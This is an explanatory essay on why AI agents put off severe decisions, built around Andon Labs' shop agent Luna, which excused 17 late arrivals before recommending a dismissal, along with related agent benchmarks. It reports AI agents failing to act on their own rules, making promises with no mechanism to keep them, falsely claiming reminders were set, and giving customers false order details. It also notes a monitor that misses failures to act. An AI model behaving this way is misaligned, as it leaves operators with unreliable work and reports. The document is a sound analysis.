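# Why AI agents put off severe decisions, and what happens when they are pressed to decide

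## What it means for an AI agent to put off a decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts over many steps, using tools such as email, payments and saved notes. Companies have begun to give agents long jobs, such as running a shop, buying its stock and scheduling its staff. Sometimes an agent has a written rule, a record showing that the rule applies and the authority to carry it out, but still does nothing. In the best-documented case, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop did not recommend dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts until its operators prompted it, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

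### How an agent runs

The language model only turns text into more text. Engineers call the ordinary software around it the harness; Fortune (2026) reports a comparison of the harness to an operating system that sits on top of the model. The harness combines the agent's instructions, recent messages and perhaps some saved notes into a text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or make a payment. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns a reply without a tool request, and then the agent stops.

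A model's context window, the text it can read at one time, has a maximum length. Over a job of several weeks, the harness has to drop or condense older material, so a rule the agent wrote in April may survive in June only as a file. The rule has no effect on the model's output while it is outside the context window. Either the harness loads the file by default, or the model has to request it without seeing the rule.

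An agent runs only when a message or a timer starts it, and does nothing between runs. A human manager who leaves a problem alone for three weeks might think of it at any time in those weeks, but an agent can think of it only during a run, and most runs concern other business. It therefore makes more sense to measure an agent's delay in runs than in days, by counting the runs in which the decision was due and the agent did not make it.

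*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) builds these conditions into a test of prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something later at the right moment. The agent works through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity and any postponed tasks to carry out. Eleven sources of information, such as a clock and an email inbox, stay hidden unless the agent queries them. A task is due if it is still valid and its condition holds at that step. An agent can fail by missing a due task or by carrying out a task too early. Liu and Gabriel found that set-ups that caught more due tasks often raised more false alarms. Some agents kept a running to-do list, and others received a "heartbeat", a periodic nudge to consider checking the hidden sources.

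An agent that has found the right instruction may still need to wait before following it. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may lead the agent to recall the request, but it should not send the slides until it receives the approval notice. Their memory system therefore chooses at each step whether to act, observe (fetch a specific missing fact) or wait.

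### Five kinds of inaction

Suppose an agent manages a café and buys bread from a bakery. Its saved notes say that after three late deliveries in a month, it should cancel the contract and order from the reserve supplier. The bakery has now been late four times, and the agent has just placed next week's order with it as usual. A customer who sees the bakery's van outside can't tell why the agent kept the contract. The agent's log, which records every text the model read and every tool it used, can help distinguish between the possible reasons.

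The agent may have forgotten, in the sense that the rule or the count of late deliveries was not in its context window when the decision came due, even though the file with the rule still exists. In that case, the log contains no step between the third late delivery and the new order at which the rule entered the context window.

Procrastination leaves more evidence. The rule and the four dates are in the context window, the model's output states that cancellation is due, and the agent still orders from the bakery without citing anything that changes that conclusion. Typically, the agent would write a note to deal with the matter next week, then write the same note a week later.

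An agent abstains when it declines to act because it lacks information, authority or confidence, and says what is missing. For example, it might say it needs the door records to check whether the driver came on time twice and found the café locked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models choose to act or abstain, but all its tasks last a single turn, so it does not measure what an agent does as new information comes in. This matters in longer jobs because abstention can turn into procrastination, as when an agent reports on Monday that it needs the door records, has access to them, and has not opened them by Friday.

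An agent escalates when it hands the decision to a person. The sign is a message that describes the case to someone and asks them to decide. In an everyday example from a post in *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, the San Francisco agent, writes that it approved stock orders and schedule changes without a human but immediately reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board".

Finally, the agent may have weighed whether to switch suppliers and decided to keep the bakery, because the reserve supplier charges more or does not deliver on Sundays. The log then contains the comparison and the decision, and the question stays closed until something changes. Strictly speaking, the agent has not put off the decision, even though keeping the bakery looks like inaction.

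A log can be nearly conclusive evidence that a rule was absent from the context window, but it is much weaker evidence of why a model that had the rule in its context did not apply it. The model's stated reasons are also generated text, and they may omit whatever led to the choice.

Computer scientists use some of the same words differently. *System Switch* (2026) distinguishes selective classification, in which a model abstains when uncertain, from learning to defer, in which it learns when to pass a decision to another decision maker. In *ReDAct* (2026), that other decision maker is a second language model. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and a large one takes over the step whenever the proposal's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. In the café example, deferral has the plainer sense of leaving a decision unmade for now, for good reasons or bad.

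### Procrastination in people and in models

*The Nature of Procrastination* (Piers Steel, 2007) reviews the psychological research on human procrastination and uses its recurring elements to define procrastination as voluntarily delaying an intended course of action "despite expecting to be worse off for the delay". The person must have intended to act, since otherwise everyone would be procrastinating on thousands of possible tasks at every moment. This condition also excludes simple decision avoidance, where the person meant to delay from the start. The delay must also be irrational, in the sense that the person expects it to serve their own interests or goals less well than acting would.

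The concept of delay applies easily to a model. Intention does too, if observers infer it from the record, where a saved rule, a to-do list entry or a plan from an earlier run can stand in for a person's resolve. For the delay to count as voluntary, the agent only needs to have been able to act and to have had the rule in its context, which excludes forgetting.

The expectation of being worse off is harder to apply to models. A model may forecast that another month with the bakery will cost the café money, but often the log will contain no forecast. Observers then have to judge the delay by the agent's goals and rules. If these rank cancelling above waiting, the delay counts as procrastination. This is a judgement about behaviour and involves no claim about feelings. Steel found that the unpleasantness of a task is a strong predictor of human procrastination, but applying that finding to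 models would take separate evidence.

Repeated delay does not prove that an agent is procrastinating. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task modelled on the marshmallow test. The agent can claim a reward of 1 at any step, which ends the episode, or hold out for all 20 steps and receive 2, so an agent that defers at every step earns the most.

### Severe and irreversible decisions

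A decision is severe when it can greatly change somebody's life or livelihood, or the fortunes of a business. It is irreversible when neither the agent nor its employer could later restore the earlier position without too much expense or harm. Severe decisions are often irreversible, but a decision can be one without the other. Nobody can unsend an email, though most emails do little harm. A week's suspension is serious for the worker, but the employer can lift it the next morning. Cancelling the bakery contract is reversible only until the bakery sells its early delivery slot to another café. Waiting can have permanent effects too, since customers who found no bread may not come back.

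People put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when the options are identical. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) showed this in seven online experiments, each with 200 to 607 American participants. The paper defined a decision's importance as its potential impact on people's lives. Participants read a low-stakes or high-stakes version of a short scenario, then either chose an option or deferred.

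| Experiment | What the participants had to decide | Deferred, low stakes | Deferred, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pension plan affecting 3% or 80% of retirement income | 69% | 87% |
| 2 | The same, with freedom to switch or quit at any time | 65.1% | 79.3% |
| 3 | A laptop that the buyer could or could not return | 21.1% | 32.7% |
| 4 | A career course with almost no impact or a huge impact | 13.0% | 24.8% |
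| 5 | An apartment for two months or two years | 49.2% | 65.7% |
| 6 | The same, with a harder choice for those offered two apartments | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| 7 | The same, with one apartment both cheaper and better located | 40% | 46% |

The experiments gradually removed the sensible reasons for waiting. In the second, enrolling closed off no options that deferring would have kept open. In the third, the laptops on offer might be gone later. The fourth removed the most reasons. Participants read that no other courses and no further information existed, and that every course began in twelve months whether they enrolled now or in a month. Half of them would also lose a $20 discount by waiting. Within that half, 22.2% deferred the important choice and 11.1% the unimportant one.

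Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people treat a decision's importance as a cue that it should take time, so they spend time on it whether or not that helps. The exception was the seventh experiment, in which one apartment was better than the other on both price and location and the stakes made no significant difference. They infer that people use this cue only when they are unsure how much effort a good decision requires. The researchers regard the habit as usually reasonable and only occasionally harmful.

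That exception is less certain than the general finding. The gap in the seventh experiment was still 6 percentage points. It was 9 points (50.7% against 59.7%) among participants in the sixth who also chose between two apartments, and with groups of about 300 people, a gap of 6 can't be distinguished from a gap of 9. All the choices were imaginary, and the questionnaires listed deferral among the answers. Krijnen and colleagues accept that this may have raised the overall rates of deferral, though not the difference between high and low stakes.

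A model trained on human writing may have picked up the same habit, but experiments on people cannot confirm this. Their design could be used to test it, by holding the options and the information fixed, raising the stakes and seeing whether delay increases. The experiments also give some reason to expect a smaller effect where a written rule already settles the answer, as it seems to do for the bakery, because extra time is less useful there.

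### Three explanations and three interventions

An agent might leave the bakery contract in place for three main reasons. It may have forgotten the rule, because the rule was outside its context window and nothing prompted it to look. It may have been reluctant to apply a rule it could see, because its training inclined it against harming a particular person or firm. Or it may have been justifiably cautious, because it did not yet have enough evidence or authority to cancel, or because a mistake would have done too much harm.

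Observers can test these explanations by changing what the agent reads. A policy reminder tells the agent to find or reread a stored policy, such as "check your notes on late deliveries", but adds no information beyond what is in the agent's files. A new fact is information the agent did not have, for example that the café's owner has already warned the bakery twice by telephone. A forced-decision prompt requires the agent to decide immediately ("cancel or keep, answer in this message"), ruling out silence or further delay.

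An agent that delayed only because it forgot the policy should decide after the policy reminder. A reluctant agent might reread the rule and still propose something milder, such as a warning letter, until a prompt rules out milder options. An agent that had a good reason to wait should decide once it has the missing fact. If it is pressed for an answer without that fact, it should keep its position or escalate.

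Such predictions are easiest to check when each intervention comes alone, but in practice several tend to come together. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes a San Francisco case in which a pointer to the forgotten handbook was followed by news of earlier warnings and then more prompting. Even one sentence can combine interventions. "Given our rule on lateness, is this bakery really still a good fit?" reminds the agent of the policy and asks for a verdict, but it is also a leading question because its wording suggests which verdict the asker expects. If the agent then cancels the contract, it may have remembered the rule, overcome a reluctance or simply gone along with the asker.

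## The store manager that did not act on 17 late arrivals

Luna, the agent in the San Francisco case, manages Andon Market, a small shop that sells books, candles, games and art. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, an AI research start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and lost money.

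Andon Labs described the dismissal in a blog post of 14 August 2026, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". Perrigo (2026) covered it for Time magazine the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. Later articles mostly relay one or both of these accounts, and they contradict each other on several points.

### What Luna was given

Andon Labs leased the premises for three years at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and advertised for staff on Indeed. It held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. The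 shop opened on 1 April 2026.

Andon Labs launched the project with a post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which describes the shop as a safety exercise to document failures and measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna had the power to hire and fire. However, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company promised at the launch that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now".

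Andon Labs also used a monitoring system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on every call, and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The system is probably better at catching forbidden actions than failures to act. It would also miss breaches of a handbook that Luna wrote itself, unless the system prompt told Luna to follow the handbook.

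Luna demanded little of the staff. A Pirate Wires reporter visited the shop for *the first human fired by ai* (2026) and spoke to a part-time worker who had been there since it opened, one of three people Luna had hired before the dismissal. He described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to Time figures repeated by NDTV.

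### The handbook and the late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked it whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* gives the most detailed account of the attendance policy. Three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30-day period could lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could then lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The policy is slightly stricter in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), where the third late arrival would trigger the warning, leaving Luna less discretion. Both versions allow dismissal only after a warning.

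The handbook was six days old when Luna hired the worker it would later recommend dismissing, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarises a report from The Decoder. Success reports that Luna updated the handbook after security footage showed an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour. Andon Labs says the handbook later "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but the file still existed, and Luna found it when asked to look.

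The new worker began arriving late almost every day. Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l'agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026), an Italian account, reports that the worker was late for 17 of the 23 shifts with a recorded clock-in time. The other six began on time, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth recorded shift, and 14 more followed. If the first three fell within 30 days and had no accepted excuse, Luna could have issued a written warning from then on.

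The worker wrote to Luna when running late, so Luna largely determined whether a late arrival was unexcused. One morning the worker said they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied "no problem at all", told the worker not to rush or speed, and added that the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The worker clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when nobody else was on shift, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna issued no warning for any of the 17 late arrivals and formally recorded only six.

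Luna was much firmer when the worker left the shop in the middle of a shift. It wrote "STOP, please do not leave", according to Mint, and told the worker to come back if they had already gone out. The front-door camera then showed an empty shop with the door open and the sign lit. Luna reported this as a significant performance issue to "the Board", its name for the people it answers to. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card despite a ban and ignored follow-up instructions. Luna therefore had a record of misconduct that went beyond lateness.

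The reports disagree about how long this lasted, so the number of shifts is a firmer measure of the delay. The Star says that Luna took weeks to act, while NDTV and News Anyway say months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), an opinion piece from mid-August, puts the dismissal in July, which would mean the worker was employed for four months at most. Either description could be fair, since 23 shifts would take just under five weeks at five shifts a week, or nearly eight weeks at three.

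Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal, according to Andon Labs' announcement on X, which NDTV reproduces. Luna was still lenient after Andon Labs changed its model. News Anyway describes another incident in July, apparently after the dismissal, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

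### How the recommendation changed

Mint gives the fullest English account of the exchange between Andon Labs and Luna, and TechFeed and Assodigitale supply further details. Together they give this sequence:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. In the Japanese and Italian accounts, the request also covered possible grounds for dismissal. Luna found the attendance policy and moved from taking no action to proposing a documented verbal warning. This would be a coaching conversation about punctuality and accurate clocking in and out, with notice that further problems would lead to a written warning and then dismissal.

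2. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place, including, according to TechFeed and Assodigitale, a written warning. It may have asked in the same message whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna went back over the whole record, concluded that the warnings had brought no improvement and recommended parting ways with the worker. It offered one alternative, a final written warning combined with a two-week improvement plan.

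3. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal over the alternative and carried it out. Luna's only contribution at this stage was its advice to break the news in a conversation, which Pirate Wires takes to mean a conversation with a human.

Luna stopped at a verbal warning in the first step. It said it did not think the case had reached dismissal, since "there's no prior formal step on file". That was true of its own records, but partly because Luna had never issued a warning. It also told Andon Labs, "I'm ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting."

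The verbal warning was also milder than the penalty in the handbook, at least as the press describes it. The policy provided for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals, and the worker had been late 17 times. Luna still called a verbal warning the proportionate next step under the shop's "progressive-discipline policy". The handbook may have included a verbal stage that the news reports leave out. If it didn't, Luna found the rule and then proposed a milder penalty than it provided for.

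Luna based its final recommendation on the worker's lateness, breaches of the shop's financial rules, failure to follow instructions and general unreliability. It also acknowledged the worker's good qualities. Most of this conduct had happened before the exchange began. The main addition to the case between the two recommendations was what Andon Labs said about the earlier talks.

Petersson told Business Insider that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. It saw no need to intervene because "the firing was warranted", he said, pointing to the shop's clearly stated policy, which allowed dismissal for lateness that continued after a warning. His defence therefore depends on someone having warned the worker, and the reports conflict on who did.

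### Where the reports conflict

In the message Mint quotes, Luna first recommended a verbal warning with a record kept of it. A written warning would have come next if the problems continued. Scottish Legal News and IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* call the first step a formal warning, which readers could easily mistake for the written warning in the handbook. The accounts are consistent if "formal" means that the warning would go on the worker's file.

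The sources disagree more seriously about whether Luna gave earlier warnings. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna gave escalating warnings and additional training over several months. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, cites Andon Labs as saying that Luna issued repeated warnings. But Mint, Assodigitale and Goryachev report that Luna let the lateness pass without a warning.

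Luna's own words support the second version. Luna wrote that the file contained no formal step, which it would have had no reason to write after months of escalating its warnings, unless it had also lost those records. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' wider review of its AI managers, which includes one at a café in Stockholm, also counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings.

The employee probably did receive warnings, but from people rather than from Luna. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* says that a human manager described earlier offline conversations about the employee's performance. If those conversations took place outside the systems Luna could read, Luna would have had no record of them, and its statement about the file would have been accurate. Some reporters may then have credited Luna with warnings that humans gave. The article also says that Luna issued warnings,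 so it doesn't settle who gave them.

If a person at Andon Labs had already given the worker a written warning, that person was dealing with the problem while Luna was still telling the worker not to rush. The worker would have been hearing different things from two managers. A warning in the third week would have given the worker a real chance to improve and met the handbook's condition for dismissal long before Luna recommended it. A warning a few days before the exchange would have done much less to justify a dismissal.

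Reports differ on what Andon Labs added just before the final recommendation. Mint and Scottish Legal News say it gave Luna new information, that formal talks or warnings had already occurred. IBTimes UK mentions only that Andon Labs asked Luna to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the role. Business2Community reports both, saying the manager described the earlier conversations and then asked whether the employee was still a good fit.

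That last version is the most plausible because it explains the others. A short news item that kept only half of the message would mention either the talks or the question. LobsterBlog, drawing on the Time report, calls the question leading and claims that the manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. The wording "really the right fit" is leading, but the claim about dismissal comes from a polemical article and the other accounts do not support it.

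It is also unclear when Andon Labs asked the question. The Star places the request to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit" directly after the memory search and doesn't mention the verbal warning. IBTimes UK reports that Andon Labs raised the worker's suitability twice, before and after the first recommendation. If the first request mentioned suitability or grounds for dismissal, it was more than a policy reminder, and Luna would have proposed a verbal warning despite a hint that dismissal was under discussion.

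### How far the account can be trusted

Andon Labs ran the shop, employed the worker, wrote the prompts, approved the dismissal and published the story. It also has a commercial interest in attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market the company, and concedes that his own article helps promote it. Andon Labs claimed that this was, "to our knowledge", the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

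In other respects the company's account is candid. The company admits in its post that "we had to remind her to act", and Petersson has said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier. Both statements make Luna look less capable than a company selling the idea of AI managers might like. However, they are not entirely against the company's interest, because the post took its title from the finding that AI bosses are slow.

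Pirate Wires provides some independent support. The co-worker confirmed the dismissal and described the former colleague as unreliable. His evidence does not cover the messages between Andon Labs and Luna, or the formal talks that Andon Labs told Luna about, and the company is the only public source for those talks. The reasons for the 17 late arrivals also matter, since a sick child or a cancelled bus might have excused some of them.

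The case also involves one worker in one shop and a single sequence of prompts. Andon Labs later replayed the decision on seven models, but in the shop nobody could go back and separately test the effects of asking the question and mentioning the talks.

The length of the delay also depended partly on when Andon Labs chose to ask Luna to look for the handbook. If it had asked after the ninth recorded shift, the delay would have been much shorter. We don't know how many more late arrivals Luna would have let pass after the 17th if Andon Labs had not intervened. Luna might have acted at the next one or gone on excusing them indefinitely.

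## First view: the agent forgot, and nothing told it to look

Andon Labs blames the delay on weaknesses that it thinks current agents share. According to Mint's account of the company's diagnosis, agents follow detailed instructions but don't reliably remember earlier decisions or act on their own. Luna could have applied the attendance policy to the third late arrival if the policy had been in its context window, or if a habit of checking its files had led it to find the policy again.

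The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* goes further and claims that every decision of consequence Luna had made followed a human prompt. The article is not the most careful source, since it repeats the report that Luna warned the worker for months, which Luna's own words contradict. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them without human input. Neither side gives a count, but they could both be right, because much of a shop's daily work starts with something that calls for a response, such as a supplier's email or an empty shelf, while nobody emails a manager when a worker is late for the third time in 30 days.

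### How a written rule stops having an effect

Messages about stock, customers and repairs gradually pushed the handbook out of Luna's context window, though the file stayed in storage. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays the Time report, gives this loss as only one reason for the delay.

Later the worker writes to say they are running late, which starts a run. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, some recent material and the new message, none of which mentions a handbook. The message seems to need only a friendly reply, so the model writes one and the run ends. To apply the policy, the model would have had to request a search for rules on lateness, but the text most likely to prompt that search was in the missing file.

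Losing the attendance policy also caused no immediate trouble, since a shop can still open when a worker turns up late. A missing staff rota is noticed sooner because it soon leaves the shop without staff. According to The Next Web, Luna lost the rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee asking someone to come in.

A timer can start a run when no message does. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines that its agents managed in company offices, describes a scheduled daily message prompting the model to reflect on its goals and actions. A general message like this gives the agent another chance to look for a forgotten rule, but the model still has to think to look for it.

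### Why the rule needs a running count

Luna's reply to the worker who expected to arrive at 10:45 was sensible for a single quiet morning, but the attendance policy tied the penalty to the number of late arrivals, however harmless each one was.

To apply it, a manager has to count a worker's unexcused late arrivals in the past 30 days and check whether the total has reached three. Suppose a worker is late on 3 May, 12 May and 5 June. On 5 June the total is two, because 3 May was 33 days earlier. If the worker is late again on 8 June, the total reaches three and a warning is due. To work this out, the manager needs the scheduled start and actual arrival time for every recent shift, a judgement on each excuse, and today's date. A message such as "I'll be there at 10:45" contains almost none of this information.

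Luna's log was incomplete, which made the late arrivals harder to count, but Luna never added up the ones it did contain. According to TechFeed, the log held six, twice the threshold, which was enough to justify a written warning if any three fell within 30 days.

One of the vending-machine agents in Andon Labs' report made a far more expensive version of this mistake. Running on Claude 4 Sonnet, it launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and it agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It could have calculated the losses at any time, but it did so only after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. It found costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and eventually cancelled the orders. Forgetting doesn't explain the original offer well, because the agent didn't need a running total to see that $1 was too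 little for a Cybertruck. Andon Labs attributes such deals to the agents' eagerness to please customers.

The forgetting explanation has a similar problem in Luna's case. At five shifts a week, the worker would have been late three or four times in an average week. If Luna's context window held even a week of messages, Luna could have seen the pattern without any handbook. The explanation therefore holds only if each run began with little more than the latest message, or if the record of earlier late arrivals had become too bland to attract attention.

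The second possibility is realistic. News Anyway reports that on the July morning when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and then logged "no issue". If the harness later condensed a month of such lenient entries, the summary would show good attendance, and the next run would lack evidence of the lateness.

### Promises with nothing attached

A disciplinary rule is a promise about what the manager will do later. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models back their promises with anything that can carry them out. It defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or software makes that possible. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty commitment if it says "I will remind you tomorrow". The study also counts two related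 failures, in which an agent claims to have set a reminder when it hasn't, or promises one but never calls the scheduler it has.

The researchers gave four models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". The models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their developers publish them for anyone to run. Each model received each request under 20 conditions, for a total of 23,440 responses. The conditions varied the set of tools (five options), the agent's role (a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company), and whether a short paragraph explained what the agent could do after its turn. The failure rates below are for the general assistant without the paragraph.

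| Tools available | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to human staff | 23.7% |

The condition with a scheduler matters most here because it lets the model trigger its own later run. The scheduler could fully handle about two-thirds of the requests, and the models called it in 54.8% of their responses. Of the promises that needed a call, 16.4% had none. More than half of those came in replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. After excluding them, Tang and colleagues found that 7.6% of promises had no call.

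GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did far better. Its failure rate without tools was only 4.4%, mostly because it told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked. With a scheduler, it made only 1.2% of its promises without a scheduler call. It called the scheduler in 34.8% of its responses and often asked a question before acting.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every response in the study, including its own. Human annotators labelled a sample of the small models' responses and disagreed with many of the failures it had flagged. If every disputed flag was wrong, the small models' failure rate without tools would still be at least 31.5%. The failure rate also varied with the source of the requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and without tools the models failed in 51.7% of responses to those, compared with 26.2% for requests taken from real voice-assistant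 commands.

These rates can't be carried over to Luna, which ran on a far more capable model than the four small ones, but the distinction between a promise and the mechanism behind it still applies. "Three late arrivals may lead to a written warning" has no effect unless something later counts the late arrivals. On the day it wrote the rule, a manager agent could have set a weekly timer to check attendance. This is also a harder test than the study's, where the user's request made it obvious that the agent would need to act later.

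### Losing track of time

An agent with a timer must still take account of how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, report that models do this poorly and by default treat the situation as unchanged since the last message, however long ago that was. The researchers built a dataset, TicToc, from conversations in 76 scenarios, some involving facts that change quickly and others facts that barely change. They varied the time between messages and asked people whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. For instance, an agent can probably rely on a parcel's location from two minutes ago, but it should check again if the location is from yesterday.

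No model scored above 65% on a normalised measure of agreement with people, even when the messages had time stamps. Prompt instructions helped most models only a little, but further training aimed at the problem looked more promising.

TicToc measures whether an agent can detect when its information is stale. That is a different task from Luna's rolling 30-day count, but both require the model to consider the date when nobody has mentioned it. An operator who knows about this weakness can work around it by having ordinary software calculate the 30-day total.

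### Whether full context windows cause breakdowns

If agents fail because old material drops out of the context window, they should fail more often once the window is full. Backlund and Petersson looked for this pattern in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business over a very long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model had some runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant behaviour. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when runs went wrong and when the context window filled up, and suggested that memory limits were not the cause.

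The notes to a Latent Space interview with the founders mention that Claude tried to call the FBI over a vending-machine charge of $2 a day. Missing information probably doesn't explain this, because the model was reacting to the charge itself.

The result is evidence against any general claim that long-running agents fail because they run out of memory, but it is weaker evidence against that explanation of Luna's delay. The breakdowns in the simulation ruined the business, whereas Luna kept running the shop and left out one task. A single rule can also drop out of the context window weeks before the case it covers comes up, so the failure need not occur close to when the window fills. The models in the 2025 paper are several generations old.

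Andon Labs' *Safety Report*, published later the same year, attributes some errors to lost context. When the company's vending-machine agents gave customers false information about their orders, one cause was that the correct information no longer fitted in the context window. Another was that the agent forgot to check with a tool. The second cause is closer to Luna's case, because Luna could always search the handbook.

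### An agent that recorded its tasks and left them undone

The main objection to this view is that some agents can retrieve a pending task and still don't do it. *Deferral Decay* (2026) makes this claim about Hazel_OC, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The paper is part of M-CARE, a self-published series that describes AI behaviour in the format of medical case reports.

Hazel_OC reviewed 30 days of its own commitments, such as "I will do that later", and counted 147. It completed 52 within a day and another 35 after that, 23 of them because its human partner reminded it. It never completed the remaining 60. Of the 89 to-do entries in its memory files, 55 were still open. The case report argues that the problem was motivation or priorities, because the agent could often retrieve these entries. It proposes that writing "TODO" had become a substitute for doing the task.

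The evidence for this is very weak. All the figures come from one agent's account of itself, the report doesn't identify the underlying model, and nobody appears to have checked the count against logs. The explanation also relies heavily on the agent's own reasons for deferring, and a model can generate fluent confessions as easily as excuses. A supplement dated one day later gives a different total, 142 promises with 48 broken, for what seems to be the same period.

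M-CARE also treats storage and context as the same thing, but an entry can be retrievable without ever reaching the model. To show that the agent had the task available and still didn't act, the paper would need logs in which the entry was in the context window when the agent could have done the task, and it provides no such logs.

The supplement fits the forgetting view better. Hazel_OC reported completing 94% of promises that fell due in the same session, but only 31% of those that carried over to another. After it created a checklist that loaded at the start of every session, the completion rate for carried-over promises rose to 79%. We would expect this if the agent had forgotten most of the promises it broke.

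These numbers are no more reliable than the others. The supplement lists overall completion at 93% and explicit cancellations at 22%, which add up to more than 100%. The main report gives 93% as the sum of 71% completed and 22% cancelled, so the supplement's completion figure probably includes cancelled promises. The rise to 79% may reflect the same error.

### What should happen if the agent only forgot

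If forgetting causes the delay, the delay should vanish when the harness shows the agent the rule and an up-to-date count each time a worker is late. For Luna, each message about lateness would arrive with the attendance policy and a line such as "unexcused late arrivals in the last 30 days: 3". Luna should then issue a written warning that day, without anyone asking whether the worker is a good fit.

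An experiment could separate the two parts by giving some agents only the rule, some only the count, some both and some neither. If agents with only the rule still failed to act, the missing count would be the main problem. If agents with both kept excusing the worker, forgetting could not explain why.

*Empty Commitments* gives some reason to doubt that the delay would vanish. Its short paragraph about the agent's abilities cut the small models' failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Tang and colleagues also tried a direct instruction that named the scheduler and told the model never to promise a later action without calling it. The share of unattached promises barely changed, and the models refused more requests they could have carried out. These models had the rule in context but did not consistently follow it. A stronger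 model might follow it, but the study did not report this test for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The prediction was only partly true in the shop. After finding the handbook, Luna went only as far as a verbal warning, and it recommended dismissal after further prompting. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), Petersson acknowledged to Time that asking whether the worker was the right fit was a leading question that signalled the outcome he wanted. LobsterBlog's claim that the manager had made the desired outcome clear is therefore better supported than its polemical tone suggested.

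The 91-minute late opening in July is harder to interpret because it apparently happened after the dismissal, when Luna had already found the policy. A file doesn't stay in the context window permanently after one search, so Luna may have forgotten the handbook again, as the forgetting view would predict. But if the policy was still in its context window when it logged "no issue", something other than forgetting made it lenient.

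## Second view: models are reluctant to harm the person in front of them

The way developers train chatbots also gives us reason to expect a lenient reply to a late worker. They first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on ratings of its replies, and raters tend to prefer warm, accommodating replies. On the second view, this training caused the delay. Luna could have had the attendance policy in its context window on all 17 mornings and still excused the worker, because a warning is unpleasant to receive and a dismissal does serious harm.

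A chatbot normally serves the person who writes to it, so it can usually do its job well by pleasing that person. A manager agent gets many of its messages from workers, whose interests can conflict with its employer's. When a worker writes to apologise for being late, the only thing in the agent's context window that represents the shop's interests may be an instruction to make a profit.

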